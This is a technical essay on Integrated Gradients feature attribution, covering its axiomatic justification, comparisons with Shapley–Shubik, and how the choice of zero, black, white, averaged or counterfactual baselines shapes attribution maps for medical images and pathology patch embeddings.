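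One function that changes only during that stretch is *F* = *s*(*x*₁) × *s*(*x*₂), where *s*(*x*) is 0 below *a*, *x* − *a* between *a* and *b*, and *b* − *a* above *b*. Swapping the two features leaves *F* unchanged, so a symmetry-preserving method must score them equally. But *F* is a product, so the attributions are again areas, this time in the square from (*a*, *a*) to (*b*, *b*). Because *x*₁ is ahead, the route runs below the diagonal and *x*₁ gets less than half of the total, which breaks the axiom. This proof uses Lerma and Lucas's function because the formula in the 2017 proof assigns two different values to some points.

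### A function that divides the methods

The proof covers only single paths, but averages over several paths can also preserve symmetry. The best-known of these is the Shapley–Shubik method, the basis of the SHAP explanation tools. It switches the features from baseline to input one at a time, in every possible order. A feature's attribution is the average change in output when that feature switches, taken over all the orders.

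Sundararajan and colleagues compare the two methods on min(*x*₁, *x*₂), the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). The straight line from baseline to input runs through the points (α, 3α), where *x*₁ is the smaller. The function's slope along this line is therefore 1 with respect to *x*₁ and 0 with respect to *x*₂, so IG attributes 1 to *x*₁ and 0 to *x*₂.

Shapley–Shubik averages each variable's credit over the two orders in which they can switch. If *x*₁ switches first, the output stays at 0 until *x*₂ switches, then rises to 1, so *x*₂ gets the credit. If *x*₂ switches first, *x*₁ gets the credit. Each variable's average is 1/2.

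Both methods satisfy all the axioms described so far, so these axioms don't determine which to choose. Near (1, 3), small changes affect the output only through *x*₁, and *x*₂ could fall to 1 without any effect, which supports giving *x*₁ all the attribution. But resetting either feature to zero takes the output to zero, which supports equal shares. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for one result "somewhat subjective".

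The example also shows a weakness in IG: a small change in the input can completely change the attributions. IG assigns all the credit to *x*₁ at (1, 1.01) and all of it to *x*₂ at (1.01, 1), while Shapley–Shubik divides it equally at both points. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that IG can be this unstable for networks with ReLU or maximum steps, because the gradients of these networks jump. They also prove an upper limit on how fast an attribution can change with the input when the gradient changes smoothly.

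At exactly (1, 1), the path runs along the kink of min(*x*₁, *x*₂), where the slopes don't exist, so IG is undefined. The 2017 paper's condition for completeness doesn't exclude this case, because it only requires the function to be differentiable almost everywhere, and min(*x*₁, *x*₂) is differentiable everywhere in the plane except on this line. Lerma and Lucas therefore require the function to be differentiable at almost every point of the path itself, and they limit how steep it can be. A slide would rarely violate the condition on the path, because its path would have to run along a kink rather than cross it.

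IG compares better on other functions. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) consider *x*₁¹⁰⁰ × *x*₂ with both inputs equal to 2 and a zero baseline. Shapley–Shubik divides the output equally between the inputs. IG divides it in proportion to their exponents, giving *x*₁ 100/101 of the total, which they find more equitable.

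IG also needs less computation than averaging over every order of the features. With *n* features there are *n*! orders, and each takes *n* calls to the network. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, or a slide whose 10,000 patches each count as one feature, a single order takes 10,000 calls. Researchers can estimate the average from a sample of orders, but IG usually needs only a few hundred calls. This is a good practical reason to use IG, but it doesn't follow from the axioms.

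### Gaps in the uniqueness argument

Lundstrom and colleagues found that the cost-sharing theorem does not carry over to neural networks as the 2017 paper assumed. Friedman's cost functions are smooth, start at zero and never fall when a demand rises, and cost shares cannot be negative. A network's output can fall when an input rises, its gradient can be discontinuous, and its attributions must be allowed to be negative.

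Their counterexample again uses *x*₁ × *x*₂, this time with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 0). The route goes up to (0, 1), across to (1, 1) and down to (1, 0). On the way up, *x*₁ is zero, so the output doesn't change. On the way across, increasing *x*₁ raises the output from 0 to 1, so *x*₁ gets an attribution of 1. On the way down, decreasing *x*₂ returns the output to 0, so *x*₂ gets an attribution of −1.

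This method satisfies implementation invariance, sensitivity (b), linearity and completeness. But a path on which no feature reverses would keep *x*₂ at zero and give both features a score of zero, and any average of such paths would give the same scores. Methods outside the class that Friedman's theorem describes can therefore satisfy all four axioms. In this example, the method even gives a negative score to a feature that has the same value in the input and the baseline. Lundstrom and colleagues left open whether every method that satisfies the four axioms is an average over paths, including paths that double back.

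To repair the claim, they add an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. If the output never falls when any feature moves from its baseline value towards its input value, no feature may get a negative attribution. Together with completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b), this axiom allows only methods that average attributions over routes on which no feature reverses direction. The proof adds a linear function to the network, steep enough that the sum never falls. Friedman's theorem then applies to the sum, and linearity allows the linear function's attributions to be subtracted. The result holds for smooth functions and extends to ReLU networks when the routes don't run along kinks.

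The symmetry theorem has a gap as well. Symmetry preservation applies only to features that have equal values at both ends of the route. A method can follow the straight line for those features and a curve for all others, as Lerma and Lucas show. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a compact example:

γᵢ(*t*) = *x*′ᵢ + (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × *t*^((*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)²).

Features with the same baseline value and the same input value have the same exponent, so they stay equal along the whole path. This path therefore preserves symmetry, as IG does. For *x*₁ × *x*₂ at (1, 0.5) with a zero baseline, however, IG gives each feature 0.25, while this path gives *x*₁ 0.4 and *x*₂ 0.1.

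The axiom constrains attributions even less in a slide model, because two entries of an embedding rarely have exactly the same value and swapping them would normally change the output.

*Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021), which presents an adaptive method from image research, raises the same issue. The method's path depends on the model's gradients, and the paper includes a proof that the method preserves symmetry. Sarpong and Commey state that it loses this property. The proof appears correct under the 2017 definition, because two interchangeable features with equal values have equal gradients, so the method changes them at the same rate. The method does lose linearity in general, because adding two models together changes the path.

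### Stronger axioms

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close the gap in the symmetry theorem by adding affine scale invariance, an axiom that requires attributions to stay the same when units change. For example, temperature must keep its attribution when a model that takes Fahrenheit is adapted to take Celsius. The path must then have the same shape for every input and baseline, so a method can no longer use a straight line for some features and a curve for others. Among methods that use a single path without reversals, only IG satisfies both this axiom and symmetry preservation.

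When the input changes units, the baseline has to change too. A baseline of 0 °F becomes about −17.8 °C, and a user who enters 0 °C instead will get a different map. The meaning of a zero baseline therefore depends on the scale of the input.

*Interpretability*, a forum post that repeats the uncorrected claim about path methods, makes a related argument for the straight line when the features are a network's internal activations, which is that only IG gives consistent answers under changes of coordinates. A straight line stays straight when the axes rotate, which is appealing for patch embeddings because their axes have no agreed meaning.

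Three further characterisations in the 2023 paper start from all methods that depend only on the input, the baseline and the function, without assuming a path. One uses linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity and proportionality. Proportionality, which separates IG from Shapley–Shubik, requires each input's share to be proportional to its size if the output depends only on the sum of the inputs. For (*x*₁ + *x*₂)³ at (1, 3) with a zero baseline, the output is 64. IG gives 16 and 48, in the ratio 1 to 3, while Shapley–Shubik gives 19 and 45.

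Another characterisation uses the rule that if one feature's slope is never larger than another's, its attribution per unit of change must not be larger. The last characterisation specifies how a method must treat products of powers, such as *x*₁¹⁰⁰ × *x*₂, and extends this to other smooth functions through polynomial approximations.

In *Three methods to share joint costs or surplus*, Friedman and Moulin (1999) consider a different extra axiom, demand monotonicity, under which a participant who demands more must not pay less. Combined with scale invariance, it leads to averages over orders, the family that includes Shapley–Shubik. IG violates demand monotonicity. For min(*x*₁, *x*₂) with a zero baseline and *x*₂ fixed at 3, IG gives *x*₁ a score of 2.9 when *x*₁ is 2.9, but zero when *x*₁ is 3.1.

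It is hard to say whether an attribution map of a slide should satisfy proportionality or monotonicity. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality at first seems more natural for sharing costs than for explaining models, and they doubt that any single attribution method is best.

Sarpong and Commey agree that several sets of axioms leading to the same formula strengthen the case for IG. They add that each characterisation fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. They are right about the class, since all of these results assume a single baseline and a method that depends only on the function the network computes. But the characterisations based on proportionality, slopes and products derive the straight-line path rather than assume it. LRP and methods that use the distribution of the training data fall outside the class, so proving that IG is unique within it does not show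 whether IG is better than them.

### What the axioms leave open

None of the axioms concerns disease. If a model has learned to treat pen marks as a sign of tumour, IG can give a marked patch a high score and still satisfy every axiom, because the output depends on the ink. Even a real biological feature may not be a cause of the disease. In the HPV example from Hense and colleagues, the evidence for infection was in areas where lymphocytes had gathered, and these cells respond to an infection rather than cause it.

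Sarpong and Commey classify gradient-based attributions as associations measured against a chosen reference. Reading them as causal effects requires further assumptions about how the data arose. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) makes some of these assumptions explicit by requiring the user to specify how the features depend on one another. Some of its axioms hold only under extra conditions on those dependencies. It is hard to see how anyone could specify them for the uninterpretable entries of a patch embedding.

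The axioms also give no reason to prefer one baseline to another. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the function *x*₁ × *x*₂ at the input (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), IG attributes 1/2 to each feature. With a baseline of (1, 0), it attributes 0 to *x*₁ and 1 to *x*₂, because only *x*₂ differs from its baseline value. Both results satisfy every axiom. Lundstrom and colleagues show that averaging IG over many baselines satisfies corresponding axioms, in which the average output over the baselines replaces the output at a single baseline. Any argument for a baseline of zeros must therefore be based on what zero represents in the input.

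## What a zero baseline means for pixels

A baseline of zeros in raw pixel values is a black image. Sundararajan and colleagues used black baselines for both everyday photographs and retinal images, and researchers still use them. *Explainable 3D vision transformer framework for detecting brain anomalies*, a July 2026 study of Parkinson's disease, measures its attributions against an all-black brain scan. Whether black represents the absence of information depends on the kind of image and how software prepares it for the network.

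### The case for a black image

Sundararajan and colleagues note that people assign blame by imagining what would have happened without the cause, and they use the baseline to model that absence. Someone who blames a fall on ice, for example, is comparing it with what would have happened on dry ground. Researchers call this absence missingness. It is easy to define in the game theory behind IG, because a participant can stay out of the game. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) point out that it is much harder to define for a network's inputs. A network needs a number for every pixel, so someone has to decide which number represents absence.

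The 2017 paper requires a baseline to have a near-zero score and no signal at all. The second requirement matters because an image can score near zero without being empty. For example, an attacker can imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope so that the network's score for "elephant" is zero. Attributions measured against that photograph would partly reflect the microscope and the alteration.

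A black image contains no objects, and people see it as empty. An image of random noise contains no objects either, but the team found that black may show edges more cleanly. A black image is also a valid input, since a camera can produce one. The team acknowledges that the all-zero embedding they used for text is not a valid input, and they defend it on other grounds.

The first requirement is harder to meet in medicine than in the team's own tests. Their photograph network had 1,000 classes, so if it spread its probability evenly across them for a black image, each would get only 0.001. A network that chooses between tumour and normal has only two classes, so at least one of them gets a probability of 0.5 or more, whatever the baseline.

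Medical researchers don't always check the model's score for the baseline. *Classification and Visualization of Chemotherapy-Induced Cognitive Impairment in Volumetric Convolutional Neural Networks* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) cites the advice about a near-zero score as the reason for using an all-zero brain image, but doesn't report what its two-class models output for that image. Kapoor, Sleeman and colleagues (2022) ran their model on the black image in *3D deep convolution neural network for radiation pneumonitis prediction* and confirmed that it predicted nothing.

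Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, reject the first requirement. They tested DETR, a network that draws boxes around objects and labels them, and found that it outputs boxes and class scores even for a black image. It is almost impossible to find an image for which every output is zero, so they choose the baseline from the input alone and explain the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline. They can do this because completeness holds for any baseline. But a high score for the baseline is still a sign that the model does not treat that image as empty.

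Cui and Fan nevertheless recommend a black baseline because, they argue, both people and models understand images from pixel values that start at zero. This argument is weak for tissue, since a pathologist starts from a bright, empty slide and many networks never receive the raw pixel values.

### Blindness to the baseline colour

A pixel with exactly the baseline colour gets an attribution of zero, however much the model depends on it, because IG multiplies the pixel's average gradient by its difference from the baseline.

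Sturmfels and colleagues demonstrate this with an interactive photograph. The reader picks a colour as the baseline, and pixels of that colour disappear from the map even if they belong to the main object. With a black baseline, the map for a photograph of a killer whale leaves out the black parts of the animal.

They also give the medical example of a model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient has a blood sugar level of 0, which would be fatal, blood sugar gets an attribution of 0 with a baseline of zeros, even though it is the reason the model predicts danger.

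This blindness is partly intended, because an absent feature should get no credit. It becomes a fault when the baseline value carries information, as black does in an image of a killer whale. Sarpong and Commey make the same objection, calling the zero baseline "often pathological" because black pixels are themselves features.

Completeness makes the effect worse, because credit that the black pixels don't get has to go elsewhere. Consider a detector that measures contrast by subtracting the brightness of an object, *o*, from that of its background, *b*:

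*F* = *b* − *o*.

For a black object on a white background, *b* = 1 and *o* = 0, so the output is 1. With a black baseline, the background gets an attribution of 1 and the object gets 0, and a white baseline swaps these values. Both baselines are blank images for which the detector outputs 0, so the two requirements of the 2017 paper give no reason to prefer either map.

Melanomas are often dark, so a black baseline would give their darkest pixels almost no attribution. Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, used random noise as the baseline for their maps of skin lesions.

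### Stained tissue

A slide scanner shines light through the tissue. Bare glass lets nearly all of it through and looks almost white, while stain absorbs light, so a nucleus full of haematoxylin looks dark. The absence of tissue is therefore white, and black would mean that no light got through at all. (Fluorescence microscopy is the reverse, because labelled structures glow against a dark background.)

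Suppose a background pixel has a value of 240 out of 255 in one colour channel, a nucleus pixel has a value of 60, and the average gradient along the path is the same for both. With a black baseline, their differences from the baseline are 240 and 60, so the background pixel gets 4 times the attribution of the nucleus pixel. With a white baseline, the differences are −15 and −195, so the nucleus pixel gets 13 times the attribution of the background pixel in absolute value.

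In a real network, the average gradients will differ between the two pixels. They will also change with the baseline, because each baseline gives a path through different images. At each step along the path from black, every pixel is at the same fraction of its final value, as if the lamp lighting the slide were gradually turned up. Along the path from white, the image starts as blank glass and the stain deepens. This is closer to what most people would mean by adding tissue to an empty slide.

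A black baseline can even reverse the sign of an attribution. For example, the model *F* = 255 − *x* measures darkness, which makes it a crude detector of nuclei. Its output for the nucleus pixel is 195. With a white baseline, the output starts at 0 and the nucleus gets an attribution of +195. With a black baseline, the output starts at 255, so the nucleus gets −60. The map would then show the nucleus as evidence against nuclei, because the model gives pure black its highest score. Checking the model's output for the baseline would reveal the problem.

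A white baseline is more sensitive than a black one to differences in how scanners record the background. If another scanner records the background as 225 instead of 240, its difference from black falls by only 6%, but its difference from white doubles, from 15 to 30. A baseline set to the colour of bare glass on the same scan would avoid this. Innani and colleagues warn that a poorly chosen baseline can distort IG's attributions, and they recommend that researchers always report their baseline.

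### Zero after standardisation

For many image networks, software first rescales pixel values from 0–255 to 0–1, then subtracts each colour channel's average over a reference collection of images and divides by the channel's standard deviation. Margeloiu and colleagues standardised their skin photographs this way, using the averages and standard deviations of ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs.

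After this step, zero means the average colour. ImageNet's red channel has a mean of 0.485 and a standard deviation of 0.229, so an input of 0 corresponds to a red value of about 124 out of 255, and black becomes (0 − 0.485)/0.229, or about −2.1. ImageNet's average colour is a plain grey. Sarpong and Commey note that many implementations use zeros by default, so a user who keeps the default may believe that the baseline is black when it is grey.

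With a grey baseline, the background pixel at 240 in the red channel is 116 above the baseline and the nucleus pixel at 60 is 64 below it. If their gradients are equal, the background now gets only 1.8 times as much attribution as the nucleus in magnitude, and the two have opposite signs. Pixels of medium brightness get little or no attribution because they are close to the baseline.

*Deep generative virtual staining for breast cancer*, a study from October 2026, sets the baseline correctly. Its network converts images of ordinary stained tissue into images that look like a test for the protein HER2. The study normalises the inputs so that black is −1, so it uses a baseline of −1s. If the scale runs from −1 to 1, a baseline of zeros would have been medium grey.

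### Other single baselines

Any baseline of one constant colour is blind to that colour, so researchers have tried images that vary from pixel to pixel.

The maximum distance baseline sets each colour value to 0 or 255, whichever is further from the value in the image. The background pixel at 240 gets a baseline of 0 and the nucleus pixel at 60 gets 255, so the differences are 240 and −195. Every difference is at least 127.5 in size, so no pixel is missed because it matches the baseline. But the baseline is then a high-contrast negative of the image, with white nuclei on a black background. Sturmfels and colleagues object that it contains a lot of information about the image and so cannot represent a lack of it.

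People readily recognise that a blurred image is missing information. However, a pixel that resembles its neighbours hardly changes when blurred, so it gets little attribution, while edges and fine texture get a lot. In tissue, this would favour the outlines of nuclei over broad, even areas such as pools of mucus. A blurred patch also keeps its overall colour, which may be enough for a model to recognise the type of tissue.

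A uniform noise baseline gives each colour value a random number from the whole valid range. For most pixel values, about one random number in twelve lands within 10 units of the original, and those pixels get little attribution by chance. A second run with new noise would produce a different map.

A Gaussian baseline is made by adding random amounts, usually small, to the image's pixel values. The size of the noise is hard to choose. Small noise leaves a recognisable copy of the image and barely changes the model's output, so there is little to attribute. If the noise is very large and the software clips the values to the valid range, the result approaches uniform noise, according to Sturmfels and colleagues.

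A baseline of the dataset's mean colour is closer in colour to the training data than black is, but no scanner would produce a flat patch of that colour from tissue. With this baseline, IG also assigns zero attribution to any pixel of exactly the mean colour.

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) shows the same effect in the Lorenz-63 model, a simple physical system whose state moves around two lobes. When the baseline is the average state, all three variables appear unimportant near the centre of the system. The paper also notes that an average state may never occur in reality, which can be a problem for a model trained only on states that do.

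Sarpong and Commey point out that the early part of the path from a zero baseline passes through inputs unlike any in the training data. Training does not constrain the model's gradients there, but IG still includes them in the attribution.

### Averaging over many baselines

Expected gradients, a method introduced by Erion and colleagues, replaces the single baseline with many, drawn at random from a distribution *D*. Its attribution for input *i* is

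EGᵢ(*x*) = 𝔼 [ (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ ],

where 𝔼 is the average over baselines *x*′ drawn from *D* and positions α drawn evenly between 0 and 1. Software draws a baseline and a position, computes one gradient, multiplies it by the difference and repeats this perhaps 500 times. The attributions add up to the output for the image minus the average output over the baselines. The sum converges more slowly than for ordinary IG with the same number of samples, because both the baseline and the position vary.

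*D* is usually the training data, so every baseline is a real image. *Explainable AI-based analysis of human pancreas sections*, a study of type 2 diabetes from February 2026, uses IG with a black baseline, and also uses expected gradients to avoid choosing a single baseline value. *FRInGe* (2026) describes other methods that aim to depend less on any one baseline, either by building a set of them or by weighting several candidates.

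The choice of *D* matters as much as the choice of a single baseline. Suppose a detector outputs 1 for patches with tumour and 0 for patches without, and 70% of the training patches contain tumour. The average output over the baselines is then 0.7, so the attributions add up to 0.3 for a tumour patch and −0.7 for a normal patch. If 10% of the training patches contained tumour, the totals would be 0.9 and −0.1.

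Averaging over baselines can also give zero attribution to a pixel that matters. For a linear model, the gradient is a constant weight *w*ᵢ, so the formula becomes *w*ᵢ times the difference between *x*ᵢ and the average baseline value. IG gives the same result with the mean image as its baseline, so a pixel with the average value still gets zero because the positive and negative differences cancel. In a non-linear network, the gradient varies between paths and the differences may not cancel, but there is still no guarantee that the pixel's attribution will reflect its importance.

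The intermediate images are also unlike the training data, even though both ends of the path are real patches of tissue. The image halfway between two unrelated patches looks like a double exposure, with the nuclei of one patch showing faintly through the other.

### Comparisons on photographs and tables

Sturmfels and colleagues compared the baselines on 1,000 photographs that the Inception V4 network had classified correctly. They replaced the most highly attributed pixels with either the average colour or blurred values, and recorded how quickly the score for the correct class fell. A faster fall suggests that those pixels mattered to the prediction. The uniform noise baseline and expected gradients with the training data did better than most of the others. The blurred baseline matched them when the replacement pixels were also blurred.

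In a second test, they replaced a box around the centre of mass of each map. All the baselines performed about equally well, and only slightly better than random maps. The objects were usually in the middle of the photographs, so even a random map's box would be in roughly the right place.

The team did not say which method was best. They had used 500 samples for every method, although averaging over many baselines takes more samples than using one constant colour. The replacement value also affects such scores, which *Back to the Baseline* (2025) examines in detail.

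A year later, in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test on five tabular datasets, including credit card transactions and spam emails. They applied six baselines to IG and three other attribution methods, replaced the highest-scoring features with random noise and measured how much accuracy fell. No baseline was best in every case. Constant, blurred, Gaussian and average baselines all did reasonably well, while uniform noise and maximum distance baselines often did little or no better than a random ranking.

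On tabular data, the result for uniform noise is the opposite of the one for photographs. Haug and colleagues suggest that uniform noise matches such data poorly, and they found that baselines closer to the data tended to do better. Their success with a constant baseline is only weak evidence for black images. They had standardised the continuous features, so if the constant was zero, as in the paper's example, it was the average of each of those features.

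Some recent work on photographs keeps the baseline but changes the path. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, argue that the straight path from baseline to image picks up noisy gradients because it adds coarse structure and fine detail at the same rate. Their method adds the coarse structure first. It does this by breaking down the difference between the image and the baseline, so its maps still depend on the choice of baseline.

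### Black scans and healthy averages

In medicine, choosing a baseline is best understood as choosing a question. A researcher can use a black scan to ask how the model's score builds up from nothing to this patient's scan, or an average healthy scan to ask what makes this patient's scan different from a healthy one.

Kapoor and colleagues studied lung inflammation after radiotherapy. They scaled their CT scans so that −1,024 Hounsfield units (HU) became 0 and 2,048 HU became 1. Air measures about −1,000 HU, so their all-zero baseline was close to a block of air, which is a sensible way to represent "no tissue". The attribution maps showed the largest contributions in the denser regions, including the tumour and its surroundings.

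The baseline explains part of this result. Healthy lung, which is mostly air, measures around −800, and solid tissue around 40. These values are 224 and 1,064 above the baseline of −1,024. If average gradients are equal, a voxel (a pixel in three dimensions) of solid tissue gets nearly five times the attribution of one in healthy lung. The network may well have relied on the tumour, but the map would have highlighted dense tissue either way.

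Lin and colleagues asked the same question about brain activity after chemotherapy. Their images recorded the strength of slow fluctuations in each part of the brain, so zero meant no activity. With a zero baseline, every active part of the brain can get an attribution. Their maps suggested that the whole brain might contribute, and the researchers applied a threshold to pick out the most important regions.

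Gryshchuk, Singh and colleagues (2025) asked the second question in *Contrastive self-supervised learning for neurodegenerative disorder classification*. They trained a network to distinguish brain scans of people with dementia from those of people with normal cognition, and used the mean image of the normal group as the baseline. Alzheimer's disease destroys brain tissue, and fluid fills the space. Fluid is dark on the type of MRI scan they used, so a black baseline would have given these areas little attribution, even though they differ strongly from the healthy average. The averaged maps for Alzheimer's disease highlighted the loss of grey matter in the temporal lobe, a hallmark of the disease.

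A baseline averaged across scans works only if the same position shows the same anatomy in every scan. Gryshchuk and colleagues aligned each brain to a common template but did not warp it to match the template's folds. The average is therefore blurred, and some of the attribution may reflect ordinary differences in anatomy.

In *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argue that a medical baseline should be a healthy version of the same patient's image. It should have a score close to zero, look like a plausible medical image and stay close to the original. They call this semantic missingness and use generative models to produce these images, known as counterfactuals. Their main example is a recording of pressure in the oesophagus, where the disease appears as missing pressure waves. The low values that mark the disease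 are close to zero, so a zero baseline gives them little attribution.

The team compared baselines on three kinds of medical image, scaled so that zero was black. Experts had marked the diseased region in each image, and the table shows the share of attribution that fell outside it. Lower values are better.

| Baseline | Oesophageal pressure | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
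| White | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Blurred | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Uniform noise | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Expected gradients, training images | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Mean of healthy images | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Counterfactual, variational autoencoder | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Counterfactual, diffusion model | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

Among the simpler baselines, the healthy mean was best for the pressure recordings, blurring for the X-rays and black for the brain scans, where it did far better than the healthy mean. An average of healthy patients is therefore not always a better baseline than black. The counterfactuals did best overall, though their lead over blurring on the X-rays was small or absent.

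These scores measure agreement with the experts' markings, not with the model, and Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that their classifiers may have used information outside the marked regions.

Counterfactual baselines also succeed partly because IG gives zero attribution to any pixel that equals its baseline value. If the generative model changes only the diseased region, every pixel outside that region gets zero. The team proves that a perfect counterfactual leaves no attribution outside the pixels responsible for the prediction. But a real generator might remove the tumour and leave a pen mark in place. IG would then give the pen mark zero attribution even if the prediction relied on it, and the map would hide the kind of error that researchers want to find.

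Neither kind of healthy baseline transfers easily to pathology. Brain images can be aligned, but two tissue patches have no matching positions, so averaging thousands of healthy patches pixel by pixel produces a nearly uniform pink image. A counterfactual patch avoids this problem because it is made from the patch being explained. Qin and colleagues already generate altered tissue images to see how predictions change, and such images could in principle serve as baselines for pixel-level maps.

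## What a zero baseline means for patch embeddings

Most slide maps score patch embeddings instead of pixels, so a zero baseline replaces every patch on the slide with a vector of zeros rather than a colour. The encoder would probably never output this vector for any image, whether black, white or grey. The vector's meaning depends on how the pooling model and the prediction head respond to it.

### One score per patch

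A slide with *K* patches and *D* entries per embedding gives a table *X* with *K* rows and *D* columns. With a zero baseline, the attribution of entry *d* in patch *k* is

IG_kd(*X*) = *x*_kd × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(α*X*) / ∂*x*_kd dα.

A heat map needs one number per patch, so software has to combine the *D* attributions in each row. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues sum them, keeping their signs. Other studies take the mean, or the mean of the absolute values. Suppose a slide has two patches with two entries each, and the attributions are +4 and −3 in patch A and +1 and +1 in patch B. Patch B has the higher signed sum (2 against 1), but patch A has the higher mean absolute value (3.5 against 1).

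| Patch score | Patch A | Patch B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Mean of absolute values | 3.5 | 1 | 4.5 |

The signed sum keeps completeness, so the patch scores add up to the difference between the output for the slide and the output for the bag of zeros, which is 3 here. The mean divides every score by *D*, which keeps the signs and the ranking, and multiplying by *D* restores the total. The mean of absolute values loses the signs, the ranking and the total. It ranks A above B, although B contributed more to the output, and its total of 4.5 doesn't match any change in the output.

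*Contrastive Integrated Gradients* uses absolute values on the grounds that they capture both positive and negative influences and show how strongly the model responds. But the individual entries of an embedding have no agreed meaning, so the cancellation inside patch A is part of how the model computes its output from that patch. Absolute values also depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. An engineer could rotate the axes of the embedding space and undo the rotation in the model's next layer without changing any prediction. This would change the mean of absolute values but not the signed sum, because the signed sum is the dot product of the embedding and its average gradient.

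An older approach kept the entries separate. Pirovano and colleagues used the size of the gradient, with no baseline, to find the entries that mattered most to a tumour detector, seven for tumour and five for normal tissue. Two pathologists looked at the patches with the highest values for these entries and recognised tissue patterns, such as spindle-shaped cells for one entry and clusters of lymphocytes for another. The team then coloured each patch by its average value for the tumour entries. Measured against outlines of the tumours, these maps had an AUC of 0.884 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.684 for the model's own patch scores. Adding up the entries discards the information about which features were present. However, a map of feature values shows where a feature occurs, so it may highlight tissue that had little effect on the prediction for that slide.

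### What the model outputs for a bag of zeros

For plain attention pooling, *GCE-MIL* computes each patch's raw attention score from that patch's embedding alone. If all *K* embeddings are zero vectors, their raw scores are identical and each patch gets a weight of 1/*K*. The weighted average is then also a zero vector, so the prediction head's output comes entirely from its biases, the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input.

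If the model passes the embeddings through another layer before pooling, that layer's biases matter too. A Transformer-based model may also have a learned class token, an extra vector that collects information from the patches and stays nonzero when their embeddings are set to zero. In plain attention pooling, the output for a bag of zeros is the same for every slide, regardless of the number of patches.

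Suppose the model's output for the zero baseline is a tumour logit of 0.4, which is a probability of 0.60. If a slide has a logit of 3.4, its signed patch scores add up to 3.0. The other 0.4 comes from the biases and doesn't appear on the map. A slide with a logit of 0.1 has a tumour probability of 0.52, so the model still calls it tumour, but its patch scores add up to −0.3. A viewer would see more evidence against tumour than for it and might think the map was wrong.

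Ordinary training doesn't include bags of zeros, so nothing forces the model's output for one to match the proportion of positive cases in the training data. If the two did match, the output could be read as the model's prediction without any tissue, and the patch scores would show how the tissue changed that prediction. In the HPV task used by Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues, 42 of 412 cases were positive, which would correspond to a starting logit of about −2.2.

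The same problem affects survival maps. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues describe their maps as showing evidence for a higher or lower risk than a hazard of 0.5 in every interval, which is the hazard when the final logits are all zero. But the reference for IG is the set of hazards the model outputs for the bag of zeros. The two agree only if the model's biases produce logits of zero for that bag. A model without biases, using plain attention pooling and ReLU layers, would guarantee this. For existing models, one forward pass on the bag of zeros gives the reference hazards.

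As long as other patches remain in the bag, setting a patch to zero is also different from removing it. Suppose two patches have equal attention weights and each would give an output of 4 on its own. Together they also give 4, because the model averages them. Removing one leaves the output at 4, but replacing it with zeros halves the output to 2, because the zero vector still takes half of the weight. Pooling models can't average an empty list, so Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues feed in an array of zeros when their tests have removed every patch. IG neither removes patches nor sets them to zero one at a time, since it shrinks all the patches together.

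### How attention changes along the path

As α rises from 0 to 1, the attention weights start equal and move to their final values. For a slide with a small metastasis, most of this change can happen towards the end of that range.

Suppose one of 10,000 patches contains tumour and has a raw attention score of 12, while the others score 0 and contribute nothing to the output. Suppose also that raw scores grow in proportion to α, a simplification that ignores the tanh step. The tumour patch then has 0.01% of the total weight at α = 0, 4% at α = 0.5, 45% at α = 0.75 and 94% at α = 1. The output is this weight multiplied by the patch's scaled evidence, so it reaches only 2% of its final value at α = 0.5 and 36% at α = 0.75. Nearly all of the attribution therefore comes from the second half of the path, where the embeddings are closer to their real values. The strange inputs near zero would have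 little influence on the map in a model like this.

With attention, a patch can also get a negative IG score without containing any evidence against the diagnosis. Take a slide with two patches and the same simplified attention. Patch A would give an output of 2 on its own and has a raw attention score of 0. Patch B would give an output of 0 and has a raw attention score of 2, so it gets 88% of the final weight. The slide's output is 0.24, and IG gives A a score of +0.57 and B a score of −0.33. Patch B lowers the output because it draws weight away from A. It could be a fold in the tissue that gets a high attention score but has no effect in the prediction head. On a red and blue map, it would look the same as tissue that is evidence against tumour.

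### Why the argument for word embeddings may not carry over

Sundararajan and colleagues defended a zero-embedding baseline for text networks by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with a small norm (length). A zero vector is the limit of this process, so it represents a completely unimportant word.

This argument assumes that training shaped the embeddings according to what matters for the prediction. But a frozen pathology encoder learned its embeddings by self-supervision, before anyone chose which slide label to predict. The same embeddings may later go into one model that predicts HPV infection, for which lymphocytes matter, and another that predicts something for which they don't. A patch full of lymphocytes has the same embedding in both models, so the embedding's length can't reflect how much the patch matters to each. Self-supervision may still give some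 patches shorter embeddings than others, but the difference would reflect the encoder's training task.

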